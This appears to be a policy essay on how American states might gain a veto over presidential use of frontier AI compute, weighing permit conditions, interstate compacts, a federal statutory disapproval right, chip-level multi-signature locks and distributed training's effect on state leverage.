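Because data centers are spread across many states, a president can bypass any governor who refuses him. A working veto would have to prevent this, and it would need a legal basis that ordinary permits and grid rules don't provide.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal that gives an American state or a Canadian province a formal veto over how others use frontier compute. Proposals that divide control among several parties usually give it to national governments. For example, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* would give sovereign states collective off-switches, partly to stop anyone from concentrating power inside a country. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to cap computation through law and chip hardware, with national and international regulation.

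The AI Now Institute makes the closest proposal to such a veto in *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*. It asks Congress to leave data center permits to state and local governments, and to bar the president from using emergency powers to override their laws on data centers and the energy infrastructure that serves them. This would remove one way for the president to bypass a host state, but the state's authority would still cover only the buildings and not how the chips inside them are used.

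Four designs could go further.

### Conditions in permits and host agreements

A state can attach conditions to something a developer wants. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, counted 27 states in 2026 with bills to make data centers cover their energy costs and report their usage. A host agreement, a contract between the operator and the state or town, could require more. In return for a tax exemption, an operator might promise to tell the state when one customer takes more than half of the operator's chips, and to suspend that customer's work for ten days if the governor objects.

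Only the state and the company have to agree to this, and it would stop one customer's work without closing the site. But if the customer is the Defense Department, a priority order under the Defense Production Act would excuse the operator from the agreement and let it ignore the governor's objection. The agreement could end the tax exemption automatically in that case, but the company would call that a penalty for obeying a federal order.

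Courts might also treat the agreement as disguised regulation. In a 1993 case about the cleanup of Boston Harbor, the Supreme Court let a state agency set labor terms on a project it was paying for, as a private buyer could. But in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), it struck down Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, because the state was punishing them. A state that grants a tax exemption isn't buying anything, so its position is closer to Wisconsin's.

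Congress is more likely to override a state condition on training than one on use, because the House draft of June 2026 targeted only state rules on development. Existing sites are also hard for states to regulate. But operating permits under the Clean Air Act last at most five years and developers keep expanding their campuses, and each renewal or expansion gives the state some opportunity to bargain.

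### An interstate compact

Several host states could agree to refuse together. The Constitution prohibits states from making agreements or compacts with one another without the consent of Congress. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interstate Compacts* (2023), the Supreme Court requires consent only for compacts that increase the states' political power in a way that may interfere with federal supremacy. In a 1978 case about a tax compact, the Court clarified that the states must gain power relative to the federal government, so power over private companies doesn't count.

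A compact to veto the president's use of compute would do that by design, so it would need consent. States could try to avoid the rule by passing matching laws without a compact. In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), the Court found that two states' matching bank laws lacked the classic marks of a compact:

- a joint body
- action by one state that depends on action by the others
- limits on each state's freedom to change or repeal its law
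- restrictions that bind all the members reciprocally

Matching laws would still be ordinary state laws, though, and intergovernmental immunity would defeat them as easily as it would defeat one.

Congressional consent would be worth seeking because it turns a compact into federal law, so a compact that clearly covered federal agencies could waive their immunity. The member states could also give the decision to a joint commission. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld an eight-state commission that could order limits on sewage in the Ohio River valley, rejecting West Virginia's argument that a state may not delegate its police power to an outside body.

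Every member state's legislature would have to approve the compact, and Congress would have to consent, normally through a bill that the president could veto. Congress may attach conditions or an expiry date. The compact would cover only the states that had joined, and they could leave. In 2023 the Supreme Court let New Jersey withdraw from a 1953 compact with New York because the text didn't mention withdrawal. A compute compact would need to require long notice of withdrawal, perhaps two years, or a new governor friendly to the president could take a state out when its refusal mattered.

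### A right of disapproval in a federal statute

Congress could give host states the veto. One model is Nevada's right to disapprove a nuclear waste site, but Congress overrode the state's disapproval within months. The Deepwater Port Act, which covers offshore oil and gas terminals, is a stronger model. Under the version in the U.S. Code, the transportation secretary may not license a port without the approval of the governor of each adjacent coastal state. The act contains no procedure for overriding a refusal.

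Governors have used their veto under the Deepwater Port Act, as when Andrew Cuomo of New York blocked Port Ambrose, a proposed gas terminal, in 2015. His letter, quoted in Marine Log's *Deepwater Ports Act*, cited security and economic risks and the chance of disaster in extreme weather. The act doesn't require a governor to prove such reasons, so he had far more freedom than an agency that must justify refusing an air permit.

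Who could use the veto depends on which states count as hosts. The act covers states that a pipeline would connect to the port and states within 15 miles of it. Until Congress removed the option in 2023, other states could request the same status if they faced an equal risk of coastal damage. ELR's *Florida Denied Adjacent Coastal State Status in Gulf Deepwater Ports Decision* (2011) describes Florida's failed attempt to get this status for ports elsewhere in the Gulf. For compute, the obvious host is the state where the chips are located, but if a developer built a campus near a border and bought its power from the neighboring state, both states might claim the veto.

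A statute for AI could require the host state's approval before a federal agency reserved more than a set number of chips at one site, or before it used them on people inside the United States. Congress and the president would have to agree to the statute, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override a presidential veto. Federal immunity from state control would no longer block the state's veto, because Congress would have waived it.

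Enforcement is harder than it is for ports, because a port needs one license before construction starts, while an agency can change what it runs on rented chips every hour. Congress could forbid federal spending on any computing job that lacked state approval. Officials who knowingly broke the rule would then face criminal penalties, but the prosecutors would work for the president. The president would probably also argue that Congress may not make military operations depend on a governor's consent. Congress can also repeal any power it grants, as governors learned when they withheld consent for National Guard missions.

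### A signature on the chip

A state could hold one of the keys in the multiparty scheme that Sastry and colleagues proposed, so that a large job would not start without the state's signature. This is the only design that could stop a single job automatically, but it would also need the most cooperation. Chipmakers would have to build the mechanism into new chips, buyers would have to install them, and some government would have to require both.

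Much of the supporting technology exists in a weak form, judging by Ansari's review of April 2026.

| Function | What existed in 2026 | What a state keyholder would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a chip's firmware | Nvidia's H100 has keys fused in at manufacture and verifies signed firmware when it starts | Protection against someone who physically attacks the chip |
| Counting operations | H100 counters record operations, memory access and power | Counters that an owner can't tamper with |
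| Confirming location | Software methods look feasible, with several dozen reference servers and a cost below $1 million over several years | Any information about the job |
| Halting an unlicensed chip | Detailed designs, but no working prototype | Chips with the lock built in |
| Requiring several signatures per job | A concept | A prototype, and rules for keys and silent signatories |

Ansari sorts attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced private groups and national governments. Most of the designs aim to make cheating too expensive for the first two. A state that wanted to check the president would face a national government, with laboratories that can cut into a chip and rewire it. Rewiring thousands of chips would be impractical, but Ansari sees a more serious threat in a hidden flaw in the design or manufacture of a whole production run. A president could also press a manufacturer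 to supply chips without the lock.

The federal government could also keep using the millions of chips that already exist. Petrie, who designed one of the off-switches, calls direct physical control of data centers the most straightforward way to govern compute. A state could get a crude version of that control much sooner by requiring a substation switch that its own officials could operate, but using it would cut off power to every customer in the building.

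### How a state would learn what a job is for

A state can veto particular uses of compute only if it can tell them apart. Electricity meters show that a big job is running, but Ansari notes that they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation without other evidence. The operator's billing records also show the number and type of chips and the hours of use. Software that analyzes such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work.

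Even perfect detection would show only that someone was training or running a model, not what it was for. A system that searches for tax fraud could use the same chips for the same number of hours as one that searches for protesters.

The state would therefore depend on what the customer told it. A rule like the one requiring banks to identify their customers could require compute operators to record who is renting the chips, who owns that customer and what the customer says the work is for. Chips with a protected processing area could confirm some details, such as whether a developer had run a particular safety test, without exposing the model. Ansari reports that these protections did not yet work across several chips, while frontier training uses thousands. That finding may be out of date, because it comes from an older source, which said Nvidia had suggested adding support in its next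 generation.

Classified work is the hardest use of compute for a state to check. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court treated access to national security information as largely the president's decision. A 2010 executive order lets governors receive some classified information without a background check, but federal agencies decide what to share. So the president would control what a governor knew about the president's own use of the chips. Even Anthropic could not directly see how the Defense Department used Claude under the contract between them, and a state would usually be further removed.

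Congress could reduce this problem by letting each host state nominate an inspector with a security clearance. Or a judge could read the classified description of a job and tell the state only its category, such as military logistics, foreign intelligence or work directed at people in the United States. The state would approve or refuse jobs by category, and a missing certificate would count as a refusal.

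The judge could still receive a false description. America's secret surveillance court works in a similar way, usually hearing only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to that court to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

### Would another state say yes?

A president who needs only one willing state is much harder to stop than one who needs several at once. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the difference, and they assume that each state decides independently.

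| Invented situation | What blocks the president | Calculation | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 alternative host states, each refusing with probability 0.8 | All refuse | 0.8^5 | 0.33 |
| 20 alternative host states, each refusing with probability 0.8 | All refuse | 0.8^20 | 0.01 |
| A run that must use 3 states, each refusing with probability 0.2 | At least one refuses | 1 − 0.8^3 | 0.49 |
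| A run across 4 states that can finish with any 3, each refusing with probability 0.2 | At least two refuse | 1 − 0.8^4 − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8^3 | 0.18 |

In the first two cases the states are very reluctant, but the president still usually finds a host. With 20 alternatives, each state would have to refuse with a probability of about 0.97 for the states to have an even chance of blocking him. If a suitable site on federal land needed no state's consent, they could not block him at all. In the third case, states that usually agree can stop the run about half the time.

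In practice, states' refusals are not independent, because governors of the same party tend to react alike, voters everywhere hear the same news, and Washington can threaten every state's grants at once. Reuters counted a dozen states considering data center curbs in April 2026.

This correlation can greatly raise the chance that every state refuses. Suppose national politics is hostile to the president half the time, when each state refuses with probability 0.95, and friendlier the other half, when each refuses with probability 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all 20 refuse rises from 0.01 to about 0.18, nearly all of it from the hostile half. Correlation has the opposite effect when one refusal is enough to block. If the three states' refusal rates are 0.35 in hostile times and 0.05 in friendly ones, the chance of a block falls from 0.49 to 0.43, because refusals tend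 to happen together when only one is needed.

A governor's party is an imperfect guide to whether they would resist the president. Justin's *Republican governors criticize Trump push to ban state AI rules* reports that the Republican governors of Arkansas, Utah and Florida criticized Trump's effort to override state AI laws. States also compete with each other. Each state that refuses makes the sites in other states more valuable, so the last few governors could ask for more in return for agreeing. That makes a united refusal less likely, even when most governors dislike the president.

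### How far training across distant sites has come

The better odds in the third row depend on a training run needing data centers in several states. Developers have started to build for such runs. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network between its Fairwater data centers in those two places, designed to let them work on one training job. The company laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fiber for it. Mark Russinovich, Microsoft's technical chief for cloud computing, said training new models takes more infrastructure than one or even two data centers can hold. Lockwood, in *Multicluster training*, notes that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5.

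When these systems train a model, each chip works on a slice of the data, all the chips share their results, and then they update the model together. One slow site therefore delays the rest. If Wisconsin cut off its Fairwater site during a training run shared with Atlanta, the work in Atlanta would stall until Microsoft reorganized the job.

A newer method removes much of this weakness. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, describes dividing the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model on different data. A central program regularly collects pieces of these copies, merges them and sends back the result. It waits only for a minimum number of groups, so training continues when one drops out. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, eight groups did useful work 80% of the time, compared with 40% for a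 single group.

The simulation covered broken hardware, which comes back after repair, but a state closing a site would have much the same effect. The run would continue without that site's computing power. In the table's last row, which covers this case, the chance of a block is 0.18, compared with 0.59 if all four sites were essential.

No one has publicly reported training a frontier model with this method. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Models trained over the ordinary internet are much further behind. The largest took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train frontier models like Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

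Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but predicts that developers will enlarge single campuses first. States would have the most leverage over runs that are too big for one campus and too tightly synchronized to continue if a site shuts down. The period when developers depend on such runs may be short, and it could end before anyone passes a compact or builds a new chip.

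### What a veto costs, and how to limit the damage

A state veto would also stop things that most people want. Suppose hospitals across the country are under cyberattack and the Defense Department needs 100,000 chips to find and repair the flaw. The work would involve probing software for weaknesses, which could look like preparing an attack. A cautious governor might refuse, or ask for a week to decide. A week could be too long, since the July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

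Governors could also hold out for money. If a month's delay would cost a developer $300 million, a governor whose signature is necessary could demand almost that much, whether or not the state objected to the run. If the run needed approval from three states, each could do the same, and their combined demands could exceed what the run was worth. A statute could discourage this by fixing the fee a host state receives and forbidding any other payment in return for consent.

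Time limits and override rules deal with different parts of the problem. The first two rows below describe existing federal law. The third is the order that Newsom's experts recommended, and the last is a hypothetical rule for urgent federal jobs.

| Rule | Time to decide | If the state does nothing | Who can reverse the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Port Act | 45 days after the last public hearing | The law presumes approval | Only a new act of Congress |
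| Nuclear Waste Policy Act | 60 days | The site stands | Both houses, by simple majority |
| California's proposed shutdown order | No wait; the order takes effect immediately | The model keeps running | A court |
| Emergency start | 72 hours after the job begins | The job stops | Both houses, by simple majority |

A deadline is meant to stop a governor from blocking a job by ignoring it, but the number of days matters less than what happens if the state doesn't answer. If silence means approval, an agency has a reason to file a vague request and hope that nobody reads it in time. If silence means refusal, a state can block everything without giving a reason. Training and use need different rules. A training run that lasts for months can wait two weeks for an answer, so silence could reasonably count as refusal, but many uses of a finished model can't wait that long.

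The emergency start would handle the hospital case because the work would begin at once and the state would decide afterwards. But it would also give a president three days in which no state could stop him, perhaps long enough to arrest opponents or copy a model onto military machines. A president could stretch the definition of an emergency, too. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives presidents 60 days to end hostilities that Congress hasn't authorized, and in 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past that limit by arguing that the operation did not amount to hostilities.

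Letting Congress override a state's veto is a good remedy when a governor is greedy or mistaken, and it leaves the veto in place against a president who acts without Congress. But if the president's party controls both houses, a simple majority may approve any override he asks for. Requiring 60% of each house would make an override harder to pass, but it would also let a minority of legislators keep a harmful veto in force.

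Courts can act faster than Congress, as they did when Trump deployed the National Guard, and a judge could reverse a state's refusal to allow a computing job if the state had no lawful reason for it. For the veto to work, the job must stay paused while the judge decides, because otherwise the state could only object. But that pause means even an unjustified refusal can delay an urgent defense for days.

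For some disputes, the Deepwater Port Act offers a milder remedy than a veto. If a governor reports that a port would be inconsistent with the state's environmental or land-use programs, the secretary must attach conditions to the license that make it consistent. A compute statute could do the same for objections that can be resolved without blocking a job. For example, a governor worried about surveillance might accept a job that excluded data on the state's residents if an inspector could verify the exclusion.
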